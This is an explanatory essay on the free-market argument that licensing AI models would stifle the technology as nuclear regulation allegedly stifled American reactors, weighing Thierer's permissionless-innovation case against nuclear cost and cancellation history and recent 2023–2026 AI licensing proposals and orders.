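# The Free-Market Argument That AI Licensing Would Repeat the History of Nuclear Regulation

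## Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

AI licensing is a legal requirement to get government approval before training or releasing certain AI models. Some free-market policy analysts in the United States oppose it, partly because they think American regulators stopped the growth of nuclear power by making its builders prove safety in advance, and that licensing would do the same to AI. Their argument is part of an older dispute about how to treat new technology in general. Permissionless innovation is the policy of letting people try a new technology until someone shows that it does harm. Under the precautionary principle, people must wait until they have shown that it doesn't.

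The best-known advocate of permissionless innovation is Adam Thierer, who does not claim to have coined the phrase. He started in 1991 at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, and later worked in Washington for the conservative Heritage Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. He directed telecommunications studies at Cato until he left in 2005 for the Progress & Freedom Foundation, according to Cato Unbound's *Adam Thierer*. He then spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and joined the R Street Institute in 2022, according to R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*. He was still there in September 2026, when he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent AI in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*.

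The word "libertarian" fits some of this camp better than the rest, though critics like to apply it to everyone. It suits Cato and Reason, a magazine with the motto "Free Minds and Free Markets" that has an author page for Thierer. It fits the R Street Institute less well. *About R Street* gives the institute's aim as "to support free markets and limited, effective government", which implies a state that does fewer things well rather than no state at all. Thierer's own view is somewhere between the two, and the term "free-market" applies to all of them.

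### The two defaults

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) reduces technology policy to a "permission question", which is whether inventors must get public officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. His default is to let people try out new products and ways of doing business without asking first, unless someone has a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Otherwise, he argues, society can deal with problems as they appear. He defines the opposing view as holding innovations back "until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harms".

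Thierer compares a moderate version of permissionless innovation with an extreme version of the precautionary principle. He defines permissionless innovation so that an objector has to make a compelling case about serious harm. The precautionary principle, as he defines it, requires a developer to rule out harm of every kind, including harm to cultural norms and traditions, which nobody could do.

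In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer takes the Wingspread statement as the classic text of the precautionary principle. Thirty-two scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed it in January 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The sentence he quotes calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. He concludes that almost every version of the principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent".

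The sentence Thierer quotes doesn't fully support "guilty until proven innocent", because it allows action on incomplete evidence without assigning the burden of proof. The next sentence of the Wingspread statement, which he leaves out, places that burden on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public. "Guilty" is therefore a fair gloss on Wingspread, but "until proven innocent" is more of a stretch, since the signers did not say how much proof would be enough. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, did set a standard in 2002, when he interpreted the principle as barring a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". The position Thierer criticizes does exist, though it is at the extreme end of precautionary views.

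In the 2022 essay, he calls the two principles poles with many hybrids between them, and says the real issue is whether the default is closer to a red light or a green one. (He calls his own side the "proactionary principle" there, following the philosopher Max More, and treats the term as equivalent to "permissionless innovation.") Shorter statements of the argument tend to leave out the hybrids. R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, for example, presents the matter as a choice that policymakers must make between two defaults.

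Permissionless innovation would still leave much law in place. Thierer mostly wants rules that apply after harm has occurred (*ex post*), rather than rules that apply before anyone may use a product (*ex ante*). People who suffer an injury or a broken contract can sue, alone or as a class. Agencies can recall products, and consumer-protection law applies to new products as well as old ones. He also favours soft law, meaning standards, codes and best practices that guide behaviour but aren't directly enforceable. One of his examples is the AI risk-management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, had in draft in 2022. He likes it because its drafters planned to respond to new risks as they emerge instead of listing them all beforehand.

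Soft law can be enforced even when no statute requires it. In his 2014 book, Thierer draws on his Mercatus colleague Eli Dourado's account of internet security, where response teams in many countries share what they learn about viruses and network operators can cut off a network that ignores their warnings. Thierer acknowledges that soft law has flaws, and has described it with Churchill's line about democracy, as the worst system apart from the others.

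His case for acting afterwards rests partly on the limits of what regulators can know. He argues that rules written in advance address problems that never materialise, miss problems nobody foresaw, and go out of date. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. But a rule's age doesn't show that it is bad, since some rules stay unchanged because they work.

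### Trial, error and the learning curve

So far this is a preference about who should carry the burden of proof. It becomes a prediction when Thierer adds a claim about how technologies improve, which he takes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Thierer (2016), in the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, quotes Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* on the folly of "trial without error". Wildavsky argues that if people must know how things will turn out before they act, they can't act at all. He also argues that people try fewer new things when trying them gets harder, so caution about a new technology can prolong the hazards they already live with.

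The 2022 essay ties this to the learning curve, in which makers find their mistakes, improve the design, and lower unit costs as they build more. Thierer says prior approval "derails" this process. He relies on J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2021) and argued that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in several fields, including nuclear power. *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (Thierer, 2022) makes the same charge about energy and transportation generally.

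Thierer describes the curve in words. The usual formula assumes that unit cost falls by a fixed share, r, each time the total number built doubles. The cost of the nth unit is then

C(n) = C(1) × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit and log₂ n is the number of doublings so far. Suppose r is 20 percent. The second unit costs 80 percent of the first, the fourth costs 64 percent, and the eighth costs 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Now suppose that building stops after two units. Cost stays at 80 percent. The 51 percent unit never exists, so nobody can point to it and complain, and this is why Thierer talks so much about the "unseen" costs of precaution.

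The timing of a stop also matters. Going from the first unit to the eighth cuts the cost roughly in half, but the next cut of that proportion doesn't come until the sixty-fourth. A rule that blocks a few early units therefore prevents far more learning per unit than one that blocks the same number later.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows what happens if building stops, which licensing doesn't necessarily cause. If approval takes a month, n grows much as before, but if it takes ten years, n may well stay at two. The learning share r can also vary. Costs can fail to fall for reasons unrelated to permission, for instance because builders keep changing the design and lose what they learned. People also learn from prototypes and supervised pilots, so learning doesn't have to wait for general release. Showing that prior approval prevents learning therefore requires evidence about how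 a particular licensing system behaved.

The formula also leaves out how much harm the errors do. Trial and error works when a society can survive the error and repair the damage. A lawsuit is a poor remedy if the damage is permanent or exceeds what the defendant could pay. Thierer accepts this, which is why he has a test for exceptions.

### Thierer's test for precaution

The 2014 edition dealt with exceptions in passing, as "extremely rare scenarios". In the 2016 edition, Thierer says the main question he got about the first edition was when it makes sense to regulate in advance, and he added a section to answer it. He also added a caveat to the preface that permissionless innovation "is not an absolutist position that denies any role for government".

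The new section has a two-column table showing when precaution might make sense and when it generally doesn't. The first column lists harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The second lists harms that are highly improbable, intangible, distant or unclear in timing, reversible and mundane. Uranium and bazookas are the author's examples of things that governments rightly restrict. The table doesn't specify whether a harm has to meet all five conditions or just one to justify precaution.

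His later wordings differ on whether a harm must meet all the conditions or only one. In the 2022 essay, he lists the harms that generally warrant the most extreme controls by repeating the five conditions, adding a sixth and joining them with "or", so that the list ends "catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he uses "and" instead, saying the grounds for precaution are stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

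One hard case would be a laboratory that wants to release an engineered fungus to kill a crop pest. If the fungus jumped to wheat, it could destroy harvests around the world, and no one can reliably estimate the chance of that. Under "or", one condition is enough, so the laboratory can be made to wait because the harm would be catastrophic. Under "and", the harm must also be highly probable, which no one can show, so the release goes ahead. The 2016 table gives no firm answer, because the harm belongs in the left-hand column for its size and arguably in the right-hand one for its unclear timing. Much of the worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, concerns harms like this one, which would be catastrophic but have an unknown probability.

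The essay is a better guide to Thierer's meaning than the interview, because people choose conjunctions less carefully when they speak. The essay's examples also fit "or". Thierer says there that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already satisfy the test, and profiling, whatever its wrongs, is hardly catastrophic in the way that a failed world harvest is. But "or" can't be quite right as written, because even a paper cut is tangible and immediate and would pass the test. Thierer must be weighing the conditions against each other, but he doesn't explain how.

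His fallback is benefit-cost analysis, which he wants regulators to carry out before they impose any restriction. This doesn't help with the fungus. Suppose the damage would come to $1 trillion and a decent containment programme costs $100 million. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and containment is a bargain. At one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and containment is a waste. When nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, the decision depends on the default, which is what was in dispute to begin with. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) tries to improve on this by grounding precaution in probability theory. It observes that policymakers tend to treat different risks as alike, and tries to separate the cases that call for precaution from those that don't.

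### The charge of caricature

In *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* (2021), Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University compare permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle as they appear in AI policymaking. They think the contrast is unfairly drawn. Emotional AI's summary of their white paper, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, criticizes "straw man caricatures" of precaution and a false choice between innovation and regulation. Their case study is the European Union's then-draft AI rules, which proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation, and left most of the rest to voluntary codes of conduct and transparency duties. Rosner and Bakir point out that advocates of permissionless innovation ask for these same codes and transparency measures.

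The texts support them. The best-known statement of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is much milder than Wingspread. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The clause does not put the burden of proof on developers, and its reference to cost includes the weighing that Thierer accuses precaution of skipping. This contradicts his claim about "almost all varieties". However, according to the same summary, permissionless innovation presents government regulation as "the enemy of innovation", which is not the position taken in the 2016 preface.

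*The PP and innovation*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, takes a similar position to theirs. It argues that precaution should govern how a technology comes into use rather than be a simple yes or no. The chapter imagines a regulator who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine, knowing modern climate science. A ban would have forgone industrial prosperity, and a simple approval would have ignored the warming. The regulator could instead permit the engine subject to periodic review, or start with small pilots and adjust the rules as results came in. Wildavsky might not have minded this supervised form of trial and error.

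But the OECD also concedes that when officials apply the precautionary principle at a high political level, it tends to become a yes-or-no decision, which it isn't meant to be. In energy policy, governments have arguably invoked it for choices based more on public perception than on careful assessment. A free-market analyst can fairly reply that how agencies apply the principle matters more than how it works at its best.

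Thierer replies that a permissive regime can carry the same values as a precautionary one, provided it pursues them flexibly. For this claim, his 2022 essay cites *Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible* (2017), his Technology Liberation Front blog post about the "responsible innovation" movement, whose members want designers to build certain values into a product before its release. In the post, he reports meeting scepticism and sometimes "outright hostility" at university seminars when he suggested that the two approaches were compatible. Hemphill's *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020) compared the approaches component by component and likewise found substantially more similarities than differences.

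Thierer admits that both labels are vague. He says that advocates of permissionless innovation don't always define it and often mean little more than "don't rush to regulate", that precaution takes many forms, and that neither side has an agreed account of what counts as technological harm. This is candid, but it weakens his argument, because a contrast between two vague terms can't show that any given licence is a mistake.

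The learning-curve argument is about prior approval itself, so it still holds whether legislators had the Rio or the Wingspread definition in mind. A two-year wait delays the second unit by two years in either case. But the definitions don't show how long the wait would be, or what an industry would have learned in the meantime. Thierer needs a real case to show that, and the one he calls "the ultimate example" is nuclear power.

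## How the analysts apply the nuclear example to AI

Thierer's remark about "the ultimate example" comes from the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*. "We have essentially 'precautionary-principled' nuclear [power] out of existence," he says. He is exaggerating, since dozens of American reactors still run, but his serious point is about the reactors that nobody built. Later he attacks proposals to limit the computing power that AI developers may use, calling them a "war on computation". According to the interviewer, he compares these limits to the overregulation of nuclear energy, but the interview doesn't develop the comparison. The only reason Thierer gives in his own words for opposing them is that a more powerful system isn't necessarily more dangerous.

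### What Thierer has written about nuclear power

Thierer's fullest discussion of the nuclear example is *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 essay for the Mercatus Center that the website Human Progress later reprinted. It doesn't mention AI. Most of its nuclear evidence comes from Japan. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied what happened when Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Nuclear power went from 30 percent of the country's electricity to none in 14 months. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, electricity prices rose, people used less power, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated 1,280 extra deaths over four years, which Thierer compares with a projected 130 deaths from radiation. He also reports more than 1,600 deaths from stress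 and illness during the evacuation, and if those were attributed to the accident, its death toll would be higher than the shutdown's.

Thierer says that "worst-case thinking" always tainted the debate in the United States, and that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania severely curtailed nuclear power although it killed nobody. He adds that requirements tightened after Fukushima and that political fights over waste held up progress. So even in his account, licensing is only one of several causes. He suggests that the country may have lost forty years of experiments with better plants. At a minimum, he thinks, there would be more thorium reactors, which he expects would have been safer and more efficient.

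Thierer gives nuclear power much less space in his work on AI. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) gives it one sentence in its case against the precautionary principle. There he repeats Hall's line about regulation and the learning curve and credits it to "historians", though the footnote cites only Hall, a computer scientist.

In his 2022 essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer concedes that the use of nuclear and chemical technologies "must also be limited to some degree", even outside the military, because misuse could be so dangerous. His complaint must therefore be that advance controls on reactors went too far, not that reactors needed none. This counts against AI licensing only if AI licensing would also go too far.

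Thierer's papers on AI draw their history mostly from telephones and television. The March 2023 R Street Institute study describes decades of operating licences, price controls and limits on who could enter the communications business. In the 1950s, the Federal Communications Commission favoured local stations over national networks when it granted television licences. DuMont, which hoped to become a national network, didn't survive, and viewers waited another thirty years for Fox. Thierer says computing fared better because it was "born free", and Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no permit to launch a new computer or program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since 1975, appears in a ranking of agencies by the number of rules they issue.

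Telecommunications is a good example for Thierer because he can compare a licensed information industry with an unlicensed one in the same country. But the government didn't license television stations to prevent a catastrophe, so DuMont's fate can't reassure people who fear that AI could cause one. Nuclear power is a better example for those people because its regulators were guarding against a real physical danger.

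### The argument in four premises

No one in this camp sets out the nuclear argument step by step. The following is a reconstruction from scattered remarks:

1. Requiring approval in advance stopped the building of nuclear plants in the United States.
2. The country lost more from the missing plants than it gained in safety.
3. AI licensing would put the same burden of proof on developers that nuclear licensing put on builders.
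4. AI is enough like nuclear power for the same burden to have the same result.

If all four are true, AI licensing would stop or stunt the technology, and the loss would be greater than the harm avoided.

The argument fails without the claim about the size of the loss. If licensing stopped reactors and would stop frontier AI too, someone who wants AI development to stop has a reason to support licensing. Thierer therefore needs to show that stopping reactors was a mistake, which is why the Japanese deaths and the forgone thorium reactors matter to his case. The Japanese evidence does not support the claim about American licensing, however, because Japan closed plants it had already approved and built.

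The 2023 study on existential risk is the best source on the burden of proof. In it, Thierer quotes legal scholars who propose treating AI as unlawful by default, so that developers would have to "affirmatively demonstrate that their technology is not harmful". Developers could then either certify themselves or ask a regulator for approval. A company that certifies itself faces a much lighter burden than a reactor builder, so how closely the two burdens match depends on the bill.

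The analysts say least about how AI resembles nuclear power. Thierer generally holds that all technologies improve by trial and error, and he seems to think this similarity is enough to justify the comparison. His concession about nuclear dangers complicates the comparison, because he puts most AI in a different class from hand grenades and ticking bombs. If AI is much safer than a reactor, licensing it is harder to justify, but the nuclear record is also a less direct guide to what licensing AI would do.

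### Who else makes the comparison

Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposes most regulation of AI, makes the argument most directly. It submitted its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) in March, after the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan. The response blames "rigid, fear-driven regulation" for a near halt in nuclear construction lasting "well over half a century", and concludes that AI should stay permissionless. It points out that Google, Microsoft and Amazon grew without licences. The group would punish misuse of AI rather than restrict the technology, much as the law bans drunk driving but not cars.

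James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, uses nuclear history to argue against a different policy, government ownership. *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, his 2023 article in The Hill, responds to a suggestion that the government should own AI infrastructure and let private companies operate it. The model was the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb programme in 1946. Erwin says the commission put weapons ahead of cheap electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it. He argues that its record had discredited nuclear energy by the 1970s. Americans for Tax Reform summarizes his lesson as nationalization having delayed progress by decades.

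Erwin and the Alliance give different histories. The Alliance dates the start of the halt to "well over half a century" before 2025, which is before the NRC opened in 1975. Erwin credits the NRC with correcting course and letting companies build most of today's plants over the following fifteen years, until a public backlash against its predecessor affected it too. He complains about overregulation, but he mainly blames the government for owning and promoting the technology, and he considers a separate licensing agency an improvement.

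Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, don't mention reactors in their AI recommendations, although Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which works on energy as well as AI. They answered the same White House request on the same day as the Alliance. They ask for rules on AI that are "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led", and separately for faster permits for energy projects of all kinds. They hold that a general-purpose model poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it to a purpose, which gives them good reason not to compare a model to a reactor core.

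In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue for a different policy from Thierer's, but they grant that, "if you squint", calls to head off speculative AI risks look like the old calls to regulate nuclear energy.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Thierer began campaigning in earnest against AI licensing in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, proposed licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop the most sophisticated models.

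Thierer wrote against all three. In Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video Debating Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), he calls the approaches then under consideration "highly repressive" and says that less destructive ones exist. The title of his essay on the Blumenthal-Hawley framework includes the phrase "war on computation". His running list of his AI work has more than a hundred entries up to April 2025. In the titles, he compares AI rules to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), occupational licensing, telecommunications licences and environmental review, but he never mentions nuclear power.

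Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Reason (2025) reported that it would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Of the AI proposals, this one comes closest to sharing an institution with nuclear regulation, because the Energy Department inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission, though the NRC took over reactor licensing.

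### A licence without a statute

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement without any new law, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the unsettled question of whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply.

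The department used export-control law to require Anthropic to get a special licence to distribute the models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* traces the order to a third party's report that it could get around Mythos's safeguards. The institute calls the result mandatory "preclearance", which an executive order had expressly ruled out earlier that month. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners on 26 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

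Chilson and Thierer responded to the order in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* while the models were still offline. They compare it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk, and don't mention nuclear power. In a post on X, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Thierer called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

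Nuclear licensing would have been a poor comparison here. The usual complaint about the NRC is that its procedures take too long, whereas Anthropic got no procedure at all. Chilson and Thierer ask Congress for a "balanced statutory framework" for the safety of frontier models, with clear standards and civilian control. They still oppose FDA-style licensing, but they evidently prefer a predictable rule to an official's unexplained letter. They also note worries that the order was a prior restraint on speech, an objection reactor builders never had. Mark and Scher (2025), who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, also recognize the legal difficulty, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* examines how the First Amendment and administrative law leave model licensing open to challenge.

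Thierer's 8 June essay for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't use the nuclear case either. It argues against government ownership of AI companies and takes its historical examples from airlines and communications. Its closest reference to the nuclear case is a link to a podcast about nationalizing AI as "the new atomic energy".

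Two bills would go further than the Commerce Department did. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is very close to what Thierer means by licensing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced development until a new regulator had rules and a way of reviewing models. The ban isn't a form of licensing, because developers couldn't gain approval by proving a system safe, but the pause is closer to one because it would end in a system of review.

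Thierer and Thielman's September essay for the R Street Institute opens its attack on the Sanders-Casar bill with the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years and its open-ended pause. They then cite the money at stake, a projected $10.3 trillion of AI investment between 2025 and 2032. They also see a contradiction in Sanders's plans, because he wants to fund public programmes from the profits of an industry he would hold back. None of these opening arguments uses the nuclear example.

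### Who would gain from a licence

Two further claims against licensing do not depend on nuclear history. One is that licences protect large companies. Thierer says in the R Street Institute interview that AI companies are trying to use the law to build a "regulatory moat". To explain how regulation comes to favour existing companies, his June 2026 essay for the institute draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance depends on those companies to deliver it, and so comes to confuse their interests with the public's. Kahn later ran the board that regulated airline routes and fares, concluded that the industry had captured it, and helped to abolish it.

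Compliance costs would also burden small developers more than large ones. If approval cost $10 million per model, it would take up 1 percent of a $1 billion development budget but half of a $20 million one. It also looks suspicious that Altman and Microsoft themselves asked for licensing.

The best reply is that a licence can apply only above a threshold. The 2023 proposals targeted the most capable models, and a company with $20 million to spend could stay well below that level. This protects small companies, but it does less for a challenger about to cross the threshold, and regulators could lower the threshold later. After-the-fact rules can also favour big companies. Chilson and Smith warn that lawsuits against model developers would hurt small developers most, yet lawsuits are among the remedies Thierer prefers to licences.

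The moat claim is also hard to reconcile with the nuclear example. If licensing ruined the nuclear industry, the established reactor makers lost their market too. An AI company that expected the same result would be foolish to lobby for licensing. Thierer could answer that the companies have misjudged their interests, or that owners of existing plants gained while new building stopped. But he would have to choose between predicting that licensing will make OpenAI rich and predicting that it will shut the company down.

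### How much surveillance a licence would need

The other claim is that licensing would be hard to enforce. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer says it would take "Orwellian" surveillance to stop people from training frontier systems without a permit. He also doubts that other countries, especially China, would follow the same rules. In discussing the Commerce order, the R Street Institute similarly argues that export controls work on physical goods because inspectors can check serial numbers and visit storage sites, but a model in the cloud has neither. It adds that users can disguise their location and that an American can pass a model's answers to anyone.

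That objection is strong against policing who uses a model, but weaker against licensing the training of one. Frontier training takes place in large data centres full of specialized chips, which can be traced through the chips' serial numbers and the buildings' addresses and enormous electricity bills. A regulator could start with the companies that buy the most chips. This would be intrusive for those few companies, but it wouldn't require monitoring everyone else's computers.

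How long the reply remains valid depends on how fast the number of chips needed for training falls. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 50,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year. It would take about 1,600 chips after five years and about 50 after ten. To keep control of that capability, a regulator would have to inspect far more buildings each year, including universities and ordinary offices, and Thierer's description would become more accurate.

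## Did regulation stop American nuclear power, and at what cost?

For most of the industry's history, an American utility needed a construction permit before it could build a nuclear plant and an operating licence before it could run the reactor. It had spent most of the money by the time it got the licence, so a rule change between the two approvals could be ruinous.

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission gave both approvals. Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and the two jobs conflicted. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned for a site near Detroit. In 1956 the commission's chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although his staff hadn't finished the safety review. The commission's expert advisers said they had too little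 information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the commission granted the permit. Two of the reactor's fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped.

During the 1960s the commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities thought the commission was too slow, and critics thought it was too lax. In 1974 Congress split it into the NRC, which took over safety, and a separate agency for promotion.

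In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It put two resident inspectors at every plant, tightened its requirements for operators and revised its rules on emergency planning. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. At Beaver Valley, another Pennsylvania plant, the first reactor received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit, while the second received its licence in 1987, 13 years after its permit.

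The NRC later added a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, so an owner can settle the main safety questions before pouring concrete. Two utilities applied for combined licences in March 2008, one for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and the other for two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The NRC granted both in 2012, and the Vogtle reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024.

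The popular claim that the NRC has never approved a new reactor is false, but it has some basis. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman, 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*), so before Vogtle, no reactor ordered in the NRC's lifetime had produced power. Approval also didn't guarantee that a plant would be finished. The owners of V.C. Summer had the same kind of licence as Vogtle's but abandoned the project in 2017, after spending $9 billion.

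### The case against the rules

The best evidence that regulation raised costs is that rules changed while plants were being built. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who found that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many applied to plants already under construction, and crews sometimes had to tear out finished work and do it again.

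Ted Nordhaus makes the fullest version of this case in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024). He finds that American reactor costs jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules. The first jump followed the Calvert Cliffs decision of 1971, in which a federal appeals court made the Atomic Energy Commission study the environmental effects of each plant it licensed. Reactors finished under the resulting rules cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones and took over two years longer to build. The second jump followed the Three Mile Island accident. Here he draws on *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which found that reactors half-built at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it and took 2.2 times as long to build.

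Those are big differences, and the second is hard to explain without the new rules. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the many other changes in the same years.

Critics also object to radiation limits. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to the dose. The ALARA rule requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. If LNT is right, every further cut in dose does some good, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. The Abundance Institute's *Streamline US Nuclear Regulation for Energy Abundance* argues that this removes the incentive to cut costs, because a regulator can ask a plant to spend any savings on lowering the dose again. It quotes an engineer who says the real test is "can you afford the reduction?"

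The word "reasonably" is meant to prevent this, and it can if regulators put a price on dose. Suppose they value avoiding one person-rem, which is one rem of radiation received by one person, at $5,000. A $1 million filter that prevents 500 person-rem costs $2,000 per person-rem, so the plant should install it. A second $1 million filter catches only what gets past the first. If it prevents 50 person-rem, it costs $20,000 per person-rem, so the plant should not install it. Even under LNT, which this example assumes, spending has a limit if regulators set a price and keep to it.

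The complaint about cost does not depend on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model being wrong. Nordhaus cites an NRC estimate that about 2 million people near Three Mile Island received an average of 2 millirem, or 4,000 person-rem in total. At a conventional LNT rate of about 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that dose would cause about two deaths. Someone could accept that number and still think it absurd to spend billions of dollars to prevent two deaths. However, the rules that followed the accident were meant to prevent a much larger release, and nobody knows how likely one was.

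There is also some evidence that inspectors demanded more than the rules required. In 1994 several utilities hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the NRC. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the firm found that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often went beyond them, and 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for refusing those demands. The utilities paid for the study, but the NRC's inspector general confirmed some of its conclusions.

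### Connecticut Yankee and Vogtle

The Abundance Institute illustrates the damage with two plants. Connecticut Yankee took five years to license and build, cost $1 billion in today's money and opened in January 1968. The new Vogtle reactors took 14 years to build, not counting licensing, and cost more than $30 billion.

The ratio of 30 to 1 is misleading, because it sets one fairly small reactor against two large ones. Connecticut Yankee could produce roughly 600 megawatts, so it cost about $1,700 per kilowatt. Pielke puts Vogtle at about $35 billion for 2,228 megawatts, or $15,700 per kilowatt. By that measure Vogtle was about nine times as expensive. (Its total adds up dollars spent over many years, and converting them all to today's would widen the gap somewhat.)

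A factor of nine is still terrible. The institute says poor regulation is a large part of the reason, but Pielke, drawing on a 2024 Energy Department report, lists different causes. Builders started before enough of the engineering was done, prefabricated modules arrived late and incomplete, and between 40 and 80 percent of some components failed their tests and needed rework. Few of the workers had built a reactor before. The second reactor went more smoothly and cost less than the first, so builders did learn some things under the NRC.

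Thierer could reply that the workers were inexperienced because the country had gone thirty years without starting a reactor. That's true, but it supports his argument only if regulation caused the gap.

### What was happening before the accident

Many of the cancellations came too early for Three Mile Island to explain. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 percent of American utilities' reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The last new order was in 1978, the year before the accident.

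According to their 2011 essay, electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and by about 3 percent a year after the oil shocks. At 7 percent, demand doubles in ten years, but at 3 percent it rises by only about a third. Utilities had ordered plants expecting the faster growth to continue. They normally aimed for capacity 15 to 20 percent above peak demand, but in 1975 they had 35 percent, and the surplus stayed at 30 percent or above until at least 1984. That surplus gave them good reason to cancel reactors, whatever the regulator did.

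The essay also blames interest rates, which peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981 and matter a lot for a plant that takes ten years to earn anything. But the Energy Information Administration's 1980s study, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, found that inflation made the real interest rate on reactor loans negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Expensive borrowing hurt plants still unfinished after 1981 much more than it hurt those of the early 1970s.

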